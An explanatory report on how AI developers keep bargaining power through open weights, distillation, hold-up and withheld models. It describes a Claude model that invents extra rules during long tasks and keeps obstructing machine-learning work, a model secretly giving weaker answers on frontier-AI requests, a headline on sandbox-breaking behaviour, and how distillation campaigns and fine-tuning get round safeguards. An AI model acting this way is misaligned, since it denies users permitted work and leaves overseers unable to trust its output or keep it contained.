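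Moonshot also argues that defenders need these skills. Organisations can use an open-weight model to check old software that rarely gets a security review or, as Hugging Face did, to investigate a break-in. The ability to find flaws helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them, so removing it makes the model less useful to both.

If a model doesn't refuse harmful requests, the harm it can do depends more on its ability. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in tests by the US and British governments. K3 was less capable than the leading closed models, reaching step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3.1 Pro does much better than K3 on Moonshot's own test, so weak refusals would be a bigger problem in the newer model.

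In an earlier analysis, the British testers estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. According to The Decoder, they warned that open models' growing hacking skills create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A safeguard that delays the spread of a skill by only a few months still gives software companies time to fix flaws.

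#### Safeguards that resist fine-tuning

Meta took a different approach with Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the results showed strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured. The model also met the release thresholds in Meta's own safety framework. Extra safety training can make refusals more reliable for people who use the model unchanged. However, Meta's announcement doesn't include a figure for how much of that training survives when somebody tries to remove it, which is the important question for an open model.

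Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Some train a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it, so that harmful training works slowly or damages the model. Others use unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Özcan and colleagues think it is too early to give up on these methods, though they note that critics have found them either easy to get round or harmful to useful abilities.

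Filtering the original training data has produced more encouraging results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons from the data used to train models with 6.9 billion weights. The filtered models lost little of their other abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so filtering would hinder an attacker less if they had the right documents and a search tool.

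Moonshot's cuts came later in training, so K3.1 Pro presumably kept whatever its predecessor had already learned about security. The subject also matters, because a developer can remove a lot of specialised virology without making a model worse at writing letters or programs, but removing most of what a hacker needs would also remove what a programmer needs.

No safeguard of this kind can be permanent. Henderson and Lemley cite earlier work by Henderson, which found that an attacker with unlimited resources and full access to a model can always break its safeguards, although developers can make this much harder. A safeguard that took several months to break instead of an afternoon would still stop many people. It would do less to stop a government, which could also train its own model.

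### Copying a model without its file

Even if a developer keeps its weights secure, a competitor can capture much of their value through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers the developer's model gives. Researchers have also worked out the exact values of certain layers in closed models by sending them carefully chosen requests, though this falls far short of recovering a whole model.

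Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's outputs through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges across about 24,000 such accounts.

| Accused developer | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of other answers, and replies that avoid politically censored subjects |
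| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

That comes to about 690 exchanges per account, which might look normal for a busy customer. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, and it says the developers used resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced banned ones. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for groups of accounts that sent similar prompts about the same narrow skill, shared payment methods or kept to the same timing.

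Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses and other technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected the MiniMax campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations. Anthropic's account is detailed, but Anthropic is a competitor and also used the account to argue for limits on chip exports to China. The account is stronger evidence that somebody collected the outputs than of how much they improved the Chinese models. The number of outputs is a poor measure of that improvement because distillation can work with very few, so DeepSeek's share could have been useful even though it was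 under 1% of the total.

Others have made similar accusations. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs. The White House science adviser Michael Kratsios later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. K3's weak hacking results, which The Decoder suggests fit this claim, are thin evidence for it because a model trained with less computing power or less security data could show the same weakness.

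The legal problems resemble those with leaked weights. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to build competing models, but Henderson and Lemley think copyright doesn't cover a model's outputs and that courts will be wary of bans on competition. A developer that bought access from a reseller could also argue that it never agreed to Anthropic's terms. Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, and it is unclear whether distillation counts as reverse engineering. Anthropic might do better with a claim about the fraudulent accounts, since it wouldn't have to prove it owned Claude's answers.

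Distillation can also produce a model that lacks the original's safeguards. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep Claude's protections. Account monitoring doesn't transfer, and training data made up only of Claude's answers to coding questions would contain few refusals. Which protections the new model has depends on what the copier collects and what safety training it adds.

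Banning the accounts stops further copying, but Anthropic can't take back the answers or change a model already trained on them, so it has focused on catching campaigns earlier. It shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies, and it is working on making Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. It has also tightened identity checks for start-ups, universities and security researchers, because fraudsters often posed as them. An honest start-up like Tarnbrook may now have to prove its identity before getting access, and if it asks Claude for 5,000 practice letters in one week, its requests may look like distillation.

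## When would withholding improvements pay?

A developer can't take back weights it has released, but it can choose who gets the next version and on what terms. Tarnbrook has built a product around the old version, so it may accept a worse deal to get the new one. Economists call it hold-up when one company spends money it can't recover and its partner uses that to demand better terms.

### A worked example of hold-up

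Suppose Tarnbrook has to spend $6 million to adapt a closed model for hospitals, and the finished product will earn $10 million before Tarnbrook pays the developer. The developer can end Tarnbrook's access at any time, and once Tarnbrook has spent the money, the developer threatens to do so unless Tarnbrook pays a higher fee. The product is worthless without the model, so the two companies have to bargain over the whole $10 million. If they split it evenly, Tarnbrook gets $5 million and loses $1 million. Tarnbrook expects this, so it never starts the project, and the developer earns nothing either.

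Now suppose Tarnbrook has downloaded the weights and can keep them. The product earns $6 million with the old weights, and an update would add $4 million. The developer can withhold only the update, so the two companies bargain over $4 million.

| | Developer can end access | Tarnbrook keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook's earnings if bargaining fails | $0 | $6 million |
| Amount to split | $10 million | $4 million |
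| Tarnbrook's profit if it invests | −$1 million | $2 million |
| Developer's earnings if Tarnbrook invests | $5 million | $2 million |
| Outcome | Tarnbrook doesn't invest; both get nothing | Tarnbrook invests; both get $2 million |

The developer earns $2 million instead of nothing by giving up the power to shut Tarnbrook down. It would earn $4 million if it released a weaker model, so that the weights Tarnbrook keeps could earn only $2 million on their own. Tarnbrook would still break even, because the two companies would split the other $8 million equally. A developer that plans ahead therefore has a reason to release weights just good enough to get customers started, and to save its improvements for later bargaining.

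*Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out that organisations building on open-weight models run this risk, because the developer may release later versions on stricter terms or not at all.

In the example, Tarnbrook gets the update because the developer would lose its own $2 million by refusing a deal. The developer would withhold the update only if it gained from doing so. For example, it might sell its own hospital assistant and expect to lose more than $4 million in sales to an improved Tarnbrook product. It might also price some customers out. If the developer has to charge two customers the same price, and one would pay $4 million for the update but the other only $1 million, it earns more by charging $4 million and losing the second customer.

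With a public download, Tarnbrook's competitors get the weights too. If one of them launches a similar product, Tarnbrook may earn much less than $10 million and might again decide not to invest. Competition between developers, by contrast, helps Tarnbrook. If it could move its product to another company's model for $4 million, including fees, it could still make $6 million without holding any weights. Extracting an extra $3 million from Tarnbrook would lose the developer money if the damage to its reputation drove away two other customers worth $2 million each.

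### Promises and exit rights

The developer could also solve the problem by fixing its fee in advance. With a $3 million fee, Tarnbrook would make a profit of $1 million, and the developer would earn more than the $2 million it gets when Tarnbrook keeps the weights. But Tarnbrook has to believe that the developer won't raise the fee later, and standard contracts let developers change their terms on 30 days' notice.

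Developers have some good reasons not to freeze their terms. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (Xie, 2026) studies platforms that host AI agents built by other companies. Computing costs change, and a tool may turn out to be unsafe, so a platform that promised never to change its fees or rules would sometimes regret it. The paper compares such promises with an exit right, which lets those companies take their settings, performance records and other work to a rival platform. With an exit right, the platform can still change its terms, but it can't capture the full value of what the companies have built.

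In Xie's model, the amount a company invests equals the return it can protect on each unit, divided by a cost factor. In an illustrative example with a cost factor of 4, a company without an exit right can protect a return of 0.8, so it invests 0.2. The platform earns the most when it grants 42% of the fullest possible exit right, which raises the protected return to 1.64 and about doubles investment, to 0.41. But the model also shows that the platform does better by staying closed if companies would invest about as much anyway, or if rivals would gain too much from what the companies take with them.

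On a hosted service, Tarnbrook's sample letters and test results give it something like an exit right, but that right is of little use if no other provider offers tuning on a comparable model.

### Agreeing the split before anyone invests

Hold-up is possible only if the developer can reopen the deal. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2024) models the case where it can't as a four-step game.

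1. The developer and the fine-tuner agree what share of the revenue each will get.
2. The developer pays to bring a general-purpose model to some level of performance.
3. The fine-tuner decides whether to use the model and how much to spend on improving it.
4. They sell the product and split the revenue as agreed.

The companies agree on the split before either invests, so this is not a model of hold-up. The paper treats hold-up, where the parties can renegotiate later, as a related but separate subject.

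A developer that invests less in this game reduces its own revenue. It may even gain by leaving the fine-tuner a larger share. Suppose any given improvement costs the developer twice as much as it costs the fine-tuner, costs rise with the square of the improvement, and the developer sets the split. The developer would take two-thirds of the revenue. If it took everything, the fine-tuner would have no reason to improve the model, and the developer would earn a quarter less.

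Fine-tuners may respond to the split by contributing (improving the model before selling it), free-riding (selling it as it is) or abstaining (not using it). In the preprint version, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) show that two comparisons usually determine the choice: whether the fine-tuner's share of revenue from the unimproved model covers its fixed costs, and whether the first dollar it spends on improvement returns more than a dollar.

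Suppose the developer takes 60% and the unimproved product would earn $10 million, so Tarnbrook would keep $4 million.

| Tarnbrook's fixed costs | Revenue from the first $1 of fine-tuning | Tarnbrook's share of that revenue | Tarnbrook's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | $3 | $1.20 | Contribute |
| $3 million | $2 | $0.80 | Free-ride |
| $5 million | $3 | $1.20 | Contribute if more fine-tuning would cover the fixed costs; otherwise abstain |
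| $5 million | $2 | $0.80 | Abstain |

If the developer took only 40%, Tarnbrook would contribute in all four cases, because it would keep $6 million of the revenue from the unimproved product and at least $1.20 from the first dollar it spent on fine-tuning. A developer that demands too large a share can therefore end up with customers who resell its model without doing any work on it, including safety work.

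### How a weak safety rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, apply the same kind of game to safety. The developer supplies an amount of safety *x* and the fine-tuner adds *y*. Each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue *r*, of which the developer gets a share *d*. Costs rise with the square of the work, so the profits are:

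Developer: *d* · *r* · (*x* + *y*) − *c*₀*x*²

Fine-tuner: (1 − *d*) · *r* · (*x* + *y*) − *c*₁*y*²

The fine-tuner moves last, so it's easiest to start with its choice. One more unit of safety earns it (1 − *d*)*r* and costs it about 2*c*₁*y*, so it adds safety until the two are equal, at *y* = (1 − *d*)*r*/(2*c*₁). This amount doesn't depend on *x*, so the developer expects the same addition whatever *x* it chooses. By the same reasoning, the developer supplies *x* = *dr*/(2*c*₀).

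With *r* = 10, *c*₀ = *c*₁ = 1 and *d* = 0.6, the developer supplies 3 units and the fine-tuner adds 2, for a total of 5. The developer makes a profit of 21 and the fine-tuner makes 16.

Suppose a regulator now requires the fine-tuner's finished product to reach a safety level of 4.5, and *d* stays at 0.6. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule lets the developer cut its own safety work and leave the fine-tuner to make up the difference. The fine-tuner will accept this as long as it doesn't lose money. At a safety level of 4.5, its share of revenue is 18, so it will spend up to 18 on safety. That buys √18, or about 4.24 units, and the developer has to supply only the remaining 0.26.

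| | No rule | Minimum of 4.5 for the fine-tuner | Minimum of 3.5 for the developer and 6 for the fine-tuner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety work | 3 | 0.26 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuner's safety work | 2 | 4.24 | 2.5 |
| Safety of the product | 5 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Developer's profit | 21 | 26.9 | 23.75 |
| Fine-tuner's profit | 16 | 0 | 17.75 |

If the developer cut its work this far without the rule, the fine-tuner would still add only 2 units, so total safety would drop to 2.26 and the developer's profit would fall to about 13.5. With these numbers, any minimum between 3.5 and 5 makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect, and one moderately above 5 makes the product safer.

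The last column shows why companies might welcome some regulation. Each company pays for its own safety work but gets only part of the revenue from it, so both do too little. Both would gain from a deal to do more, but the fine-tuner moves last and would be tempted to break it. Rules that apply to both companies hold them to the deal.

The backfiring result assumes that the developer knows the fine-tuner's costs, that the fine-tuner can't switch to another supplier, and that the regulator enforces the rule perfectly. It also assumes that the fine-tuner can replace the developer's safety work with its own, which is often unrealistic. Tarnbrook could add refusals or a filter, but it couldn't cheaply redo the filtering of the original training data.

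Keeping *d* fixed matters too, because a fine-tuner that foresaw the squeeze would ask for a larger share. In the paper, the companies bargain over the share after the regulator announces the rule. Laufer and colleagues found that the rule in their example backfired under four common models of that bargain. They also proved that for any fixed share between 0 and 1, some weak rule backfires.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) doesn't find this effect. In its model, one developer does its safety work and then negotiates a fee with each of several competing companies. If the developer does less, these customers have to do more, so they make less profit and the negotiated fees are lower. Under a fixed revenue share, the developer can push the work onto the fine-tuner without taking a smaller share. A start-up that pays a listed price per token is probably closer to the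 fixed-share case, because the price doesn't fall when the start-up's safety costs rise. A large customer that negotiates its own contract is closer to the case in Tsoy's model.

Tsoy's developer faces hold-up in reverse, because it pays for an improvement first and then gets only part of the value. The $4 million update from the first example would earn it $2 million per customer. If the update cost $3 million to make, the developer would make it for two customers but not for one. Tsoy finds that the developer may do less safety work than its customers would collectively be willing to pay for, because each of them bargains alone. A developer with more bargaining power keeps more of the value, so it invests at least as much in safety, even though that power discourages customers from investing.

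### When openness helps a future rival

A developer can hold back tools, technical information and rights as well as new models. Xu and colleagues ask how much of this a developer should share if a rival will arrive later. Sharing more makes the developer's model cheaper for Tarnbrook to adapt now, so Tarnbrook uses it more. But Tarnbrook can reuse some of what it gets, such as data-preparation tools, when it switches to the rival's model.

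As Tarnbrook's engineers learn the quirks of the first model, however, staying with it becomes cheaper. Xu and colleagues call the strength of this effect *k*. If the two developers later charge the same fee, Tarnbrook stays when *k* times the effort it has put into adaptation is at least as large as the first developer's openness.

The table shows the developer's best choice under one of the paper's illustrative sets of numbers, in which the fee is either 0.5 or 2.5 and openness can go up to 1.5.

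| Effect of experience (*k*) | Fee | Openness | Tarnbrook's first-period effort | Does Tarnbrook stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.13 | No |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | Yes |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.14 | Yes |

Withholding improvements pays when experience matters a moderate amount. The developer then charges a high fee and shares less, which makes it harder for Tarnbrook to switch. Tarnbrook puts only about half as much effort into adaptation as it does when experience matters little. When experience matters little, keeping Tarnbrook would cost too much, so the developer shares everything and charges a high fee while it can. When experience matters a lot, the developer charges a low fee to get Tarnbrook to use the model heavily, and can then share quite freely without losing Tarnbrook.

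Forcing the developer to share everything can do more harm than good. With *k* at 0.25, the developer could no longer keep Tarnbrook, so it would raise its fee to 2.5 to earn what it could before Tarnbrook left. Tarnbrook's first-period effort would fall from 5.14 to 3.13, but it would later put more effort into the rival's model than it would have put into the original. Xu and colleagues call this an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later gain. The requirement they study, to publish everything that helps with adaptation, goes much further than the EU's documentation rules.

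Qiu and colleagues look at what the developer earns from its model, leaving out the future rival. A closed model brings in licence fees, but the developer has to pay to run it. Opening the model gives up those fees, but it improves the developer's reputation, moves the running costs to users and lets fine-tuners improve the model more. The better the model is to begin with, the more the developer generally prefers to close it, because a strong model earns plenty without anyone else's improvements. Qiu and colleagues note that this fits the way Google releases weaker open models alongside its best closed ones.

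This matches the hold-up example, in which the developer did best by releasing something useful and keeping the more valuable improvements. But a developer might also keep its best model closed because it is more dangerous, a reason neither model of openness includes. We can't tell from a release pattern alone which motive the developer had.

### Would a safety fix make a good bargaining chip?

These models mostly treat safety as something customers pay for. Hospitals might pay for an assistant that never omits an allergy, but few customers would pay extra to protect strangers from fraud or malware. In the safety game, *r* is what the market pays for each unit of safety. If buyers pay only a tenth as much because most of the harm falls on other people, *r* drops from 10 to 1 and the product's total safety from 5 to 0.5.

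The same problem makes a safety fix hard to sell. Suppose a flaw in the model causes $1 million of harm a year to patients, and Tarnbrook expects to pay for only $50,000 of it, through lost business and settlements. Installing and testing a fix costs Tarnbrook $40,000, so the fix is worth $10,000 to Tarnbrook. If the two companies split that evenly, the developer could get $5,000, which would hardly justify the bad publicity from threatening to withhold the fix.

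Liability would change this. The table covers a case in which the developer already has the fix, the fix would remove all the harm, and the two companies split their joint gain evenly.

| Who pays for the $1 million of harm | Joint gain to the companies from the fix | Payment for the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Tarnbrook pays $50,000; patients bear the rest | $10,000 | Tarnbrook pays $5,000 |
| Tarnbrook pays all of it | $960,000 | Tarnbrook pays $480,000 |
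| Each company pays half | $960,000 | Developer pays $20,000 |
| Developer pays all of it | $960,000 | Developer pays $520,000 |

If Tarnbrook alone is liable, the fix gives the developer a lot of bargaining power, because Tarnbrook badly wants it and the developer loses nothing by waiting. If the developer is liable too, waiting costs it money, and it may even pay Tarnbrook to install the fix. So a law that makes only deployers liable would give them a strong reason to install fixes, but would also give developers more power over them.

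Tarnbrook installs the fix in every row, because its expected losses are at least $50,000 and installation costs $40,000. If installation cost $60,000, Tarnbrook would refuse the fix in the first row even if the developer charged nothing for it, and patients would go on suffering $1 million of harm a year. For harms that fall mainly on outsiders, a deployer refusing a fix may be a bigger danger than a developer using it as leverage.

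The payments in the table also assume that the companies can negotiate. A developer that has released its weights to the public can't bargain with thousands of people it doesn't know, so it matters more which company the law makes liable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the principle from the economics of accident law that when several parties could each prevent harm, any party that escapes liability will do too little to prevent it. This suggests giving the developer a reason to publish fixes and the deployer a reason to install them. According to the same source, it is currently hard to hold the provider of a defective model liable under product-liability rules.

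A contract can also undo the intended effect of the law. If a court ordered the developer to compensate a patient, Tarnbrook might have to reimburse the developer under an agreement like OpenAI's, which makes customers cover claims related to their applications. Tarnbrook may be too small to pay, and the threat of liability would then have less effect on its behaviour. Insurance could cover the cost, but it can also make a company less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that this problem is typically worse when the insurance covers harm to others, because people who could be hurt themselves still have a reason to be careful.

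The claim that safety fixes make poor bargaining chips is weakest when a fix comes only as part of a better model. Suppose the next version of Tarnbrook's model writes better letters and also stops omitting allergies. The developer may keep that version closed because the better letters are valuable, and so withhold the fix too. Patients then remain exposed to the flaw, even though nobody meant to bargain over their safety. The developer could avoid this by repairing the old version separately, but it would have to pay for extra training and tests, and Tarnbrook would have one less reason to buy the new version.

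## Have developers withheld models or improvements to keep bargaining power?

Developers have cut off companies' access, weakened a model's answers to certain requests and kept their best weights private. Any of these could be hold-up, where the developer wants better terms, or foreclosure, where it wants to stop a rival from getting stronger. Tarnbrook can respond to hold-up by paying or negotiating, but no offer will end foreclosure, so in that case it has to find another model.

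### What would count as evidence

The most direct evidence of hold-up would be a restriction that a developer lifts in return for money, exclusivity or another concession. A restriction aimed at rivals, rather than at people likely to misuse the model, suggests foreclosure. Earlier or better access for the developer's own products could be a sign of either, although a developer may try a new model in its own products first because it can fix problems there more easily. Executives' statements are also useful evidence, especially when they differ from the official reason for a restriction.

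Most restrictions have other possible explanations, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What the restriction should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | Covers dangerous subjects, whoever asks; eases as safeguards improve | The developer lifts it for a higher price |
| Scarce computing power | Affects many customers; ends when capacity grows | It hits one customer just after a rival moves to buy it |
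| Distillation | Targets bulk collection of outputs, or customers who have broken the rules before | It hits customers who don't train models |
| Cost | A little-used service closes for everyone | Favoured customers keep the service |
| Government request | Starts and stops with an official order | It continues after the order ends |

A US export-control directive suspended two Claude models in June 2026, which is a clear case of government action. Few other cases are as clear, because a company can have several motives at once, and the reason it gives can be both true and convenient.

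### Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI

Windsurf sold a coding agent, a program that writes and edits software on a user's instructions, and relied heavily on Claude. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. According to *AI Neutrality*, a policy proposal from Vanderbilt University (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), the press reported in early May that OpenAI and Windsurf had reached a deal, and less than a month later Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose its API access to Claude models. Some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors.

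An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was saving its capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Computing power may well have been short, but only Kaplan's reason explains why Anthropic picked Windsurf.

Later events also suggest that OpenAI was the reason. OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and Cognition, which makes another coding agent, bought the rest of the company. By November 2025, Windsurf was offering Claude again and had based its default model on it. Anthropic may have had more computing power by then, but it also no longer had to worry that OpenAI would own its customer.

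Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that Anthropic also had a competitive motive, because it sells its own coding agent, Claude Code. This motive probably wasn't enough by itself, because Anthropic kept selling Claude to Cursor, a bigger competitor to Claude Code than Windsurf was. Their account doesn't suggest that Anthropic asked Windsurf for anything in return for access, so the case looks like foreclosure rather than bargaining.

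Anthropic has cut off other AI developers more openly. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) reports that Anthropic ended OpenAI's own access in August 2025, saying that OpenAI had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the models on coding, writing and safety. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was not a direct customer but used Claude through Cursor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that Anthropic was "not perfectly good at preventing" other companies from using its models internally.

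### Cursor after SpaceX bought it

SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended access when that date arrived and announced a new agreement on 2 December. SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build that week.

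OpenAI said in August that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, according to OpenAI, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI could cancel its contract with Cursor only for a limited time after a change of owner, so it could have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved.

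This dispute looks more like bargaining than the Windsurf dispute does. OpenAI threatened to withdraw its existing models and said it would not supply future ones. It released GPT-6 in September, so Cursor probably went without it for up to three months. In December SpaceX got the whole GPT-6 family, and OpenAI got stronger protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs.

Those protections address OpenAI's stated concern, so they may be all it wanted. This is hard to check because OpenAI has described the protections only in general terms and, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, neither company has disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's unconfirmed speculation that OpenAI wanted more revenue before listing its shares and that SpaceX hoped to sell OpenAI computing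 power.

If OpenAI was bargaining, it had little leverage. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. Users could also have kept the models by entering their own OpenAI account key in the editor, or by going through a cloud company such as Microsoft. This is slightly inconsistent with a fear of distillation, because the answers would still have appeared in software that SpaceX controlled, although OpenAI could have monitored each user's account separately.

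Truell also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". A start-up that relies on one developer's model now has to consider who might buy the start-up. If OpenAI offered to buy Tarnbrook, Anthropic might stop supplying it before the sale closed, even if Tarnbrook had never broken a rule. That would make Tarnbrook worth less to OpenAI.

### Hidden limits on building rival AI

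Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, its name for a detailed model card. One paragraph of the card disclosed that the model would give weaker answers to requests about developing frontier AI, without any indication to the user, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). By contrast, Fable openly passed requests about cybersecurity and biology to a less powerful model.

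The blogger thezvi quotes the original description of the method in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of corrections to the model's weights. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The targets included the design of AI chips and the systems that developers use to train large models, according to the wording preserved in Willison (2026).

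Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy anti-science, and the former White House adviser Dean Ball said it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic apologised the next day and made the limits visible. The chat apps now send flagged requests to an older Claude model and notify the user. The API rejects flagged requests and returns a reason, unless the customer has arranged a substitute model.

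Anthropic gave several reasons for having limits. Its terms already forbid customers to build competing models. Anthropic says in its revised system card that it worries about speeding up other developers that might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It also told reporters that it didn't want foreign adversaries to overtake the US in chips and language models, according to Mint's *Anthropic apologises for hidden safeguards in Mythos-based Fable 5 model*.

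The limits are designed to target rivals, which is one sign of foreclosure. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. If the worry is how fast AI is advancing overall, Anthropic's own research adds to the problem. The policy therefore works as a safety measure only if Anthropic is more careful than the companies it slows down. Anthropic may be right that it is more careful, but its competitors won't accept that on its word alone.

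*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic's motives may be partly competitive and partly about safety, and that it is entitled to refuse rivals for either reason. The claim about entitlement is reasonable, but it leaves open why Anthropic refused them.

The secrecy is evidence against hold-up, because a company can't demand a concession for lifting a limit that the other side doesn't know about. But secrecy also made the limits worse for customers caught by mistake. Suppose Tarnbrook asked Fable why its fine-tuning run kept failing, and the classifier mistook the question for frontier development. Tarnbrook would get a poor answer without knowing that a limit had caused it, and might spend a week checking its data. If the limit were visible, Tarnbrook could ask another model the same afternoon.

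The episode also made later denials harder to believe. In November 2026 some users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus of Anthropic denied any sabotage and blamed a fault in which Claude invents extra rules during a long task and keeps following them when they no longer help. Anthropic had seen the same fault in its internal work. If so, the fault is unlikely to be a trick against competitors, but users can't easily tell whether a model is being cautious or has been restricted.

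Some developers fear that Anthropic will extend the limits to ordinary features of AI products and keep the best technology for its own. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* relays this fear from The Information, along with a dispute over design software. Anthropic had asked Figma and Canva to be launch partners for Claude Design, then shortly before release added features that made it a direct competitor, and Figma withdrew. The dispute shows that Anthropic will compete with its partners, but Anthropic didn't withhold a model from Figma, and the published limits don't cover design tools or hospital software.

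### Models that only vetted users can get

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, because it could find and exploit software flaws. In June it released the next version to vetted partners that defend critical software as Mythos 5, and to the public as Fable 5, which has the same weights with extra safeguards. Organisations can apply for access to the current version, Mythos 5.2, through programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

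Most of this fits the misuse explanation, since the restrictions cover dangerous subjects and Anthropic announced them. They have also eased. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. A developer that used the blocks mainly to sell special access would have less reason to reduce them.

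Less reassuringly, business customers on Anthropic's Claude Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, without being in the cybersecurity programme. Anthropic could defend this on safety grounds, because a scanning product gives users less freedom than direct access to the model. But a start-up that sells a competing scanner needs Anthropic's approval to build on the same model.

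Mythos 5.2 outperforms Opus 5.5 by enough to matter commercially. In Anthropic's test on 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, a gap of about 150 flaws. Opus 5.5 ran with its safeguards disabled, so a start-up using the ordinary version might do worse. Anthropic's approval rates and waiting times for companies that compete with Claude Security would show whether it favours its own product.

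Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, predicted in April that only the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them, and that everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions. Casado sat on Cursor's board, so he had a stake in the argument. His prediction only partly fits Mythos, since outsiders can get the full model if Anthropic approves them, and Fable is the same model with restrictions rather than a smaller one.

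### Weights that stay closed

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark in October 2026 but kept Muse Wonder closed, citing security and performance. In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without releasing its weights. Both companies have given away capable models, so keeping their best ones closed fits the theory of hold-up, but they may have had other motives.

Evidence could support Meta's security reason. If Muse Wonder failed the safety thresholds that Muse Spark Open met, the decision would look like ordinary caution. Performance is a weaker public-safety reason, because strong performance also makes a model worth selling. The $20 million revenue clause on Muse Spark Open shows that Meta was already thinking about which companies should pay.

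Alibaba's decision continues an old practice. The company also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed while releasing the weights of many smaller models, and it earns money by hosting models for customers. A company that built on open Qwen weights could have seen that the largest models were usually available only through an API.

Existing users keep the models they have already downloaded, so these decisions give Meta and Alibaba only limited bargaining power over them.

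### Fine-tuning and retirements

Falling demand seems to explain OpenAI's withdrawal of fine-tuning better than a bargaining motive does. Fine-tuning ties a customer to OpenAI more closely than prompting does. A company that wanted power over its customers would encourage them to tune more models and then raise the price, but OpenAI began by closing fine-tuning to new users.

Figures on how many customers used the fine-tuning service would help test OpenAI's explanation that prompting is now cheaper and faster. Saving money is just as plausible a motive, because OpenAI has to keep an old base model running for as long as customers use its tuned versions. If OpenAI kept tuning its newest models privately for large customers in exchange for long or exclusive contracts, that would suggest it wanted to keep bargaining power.

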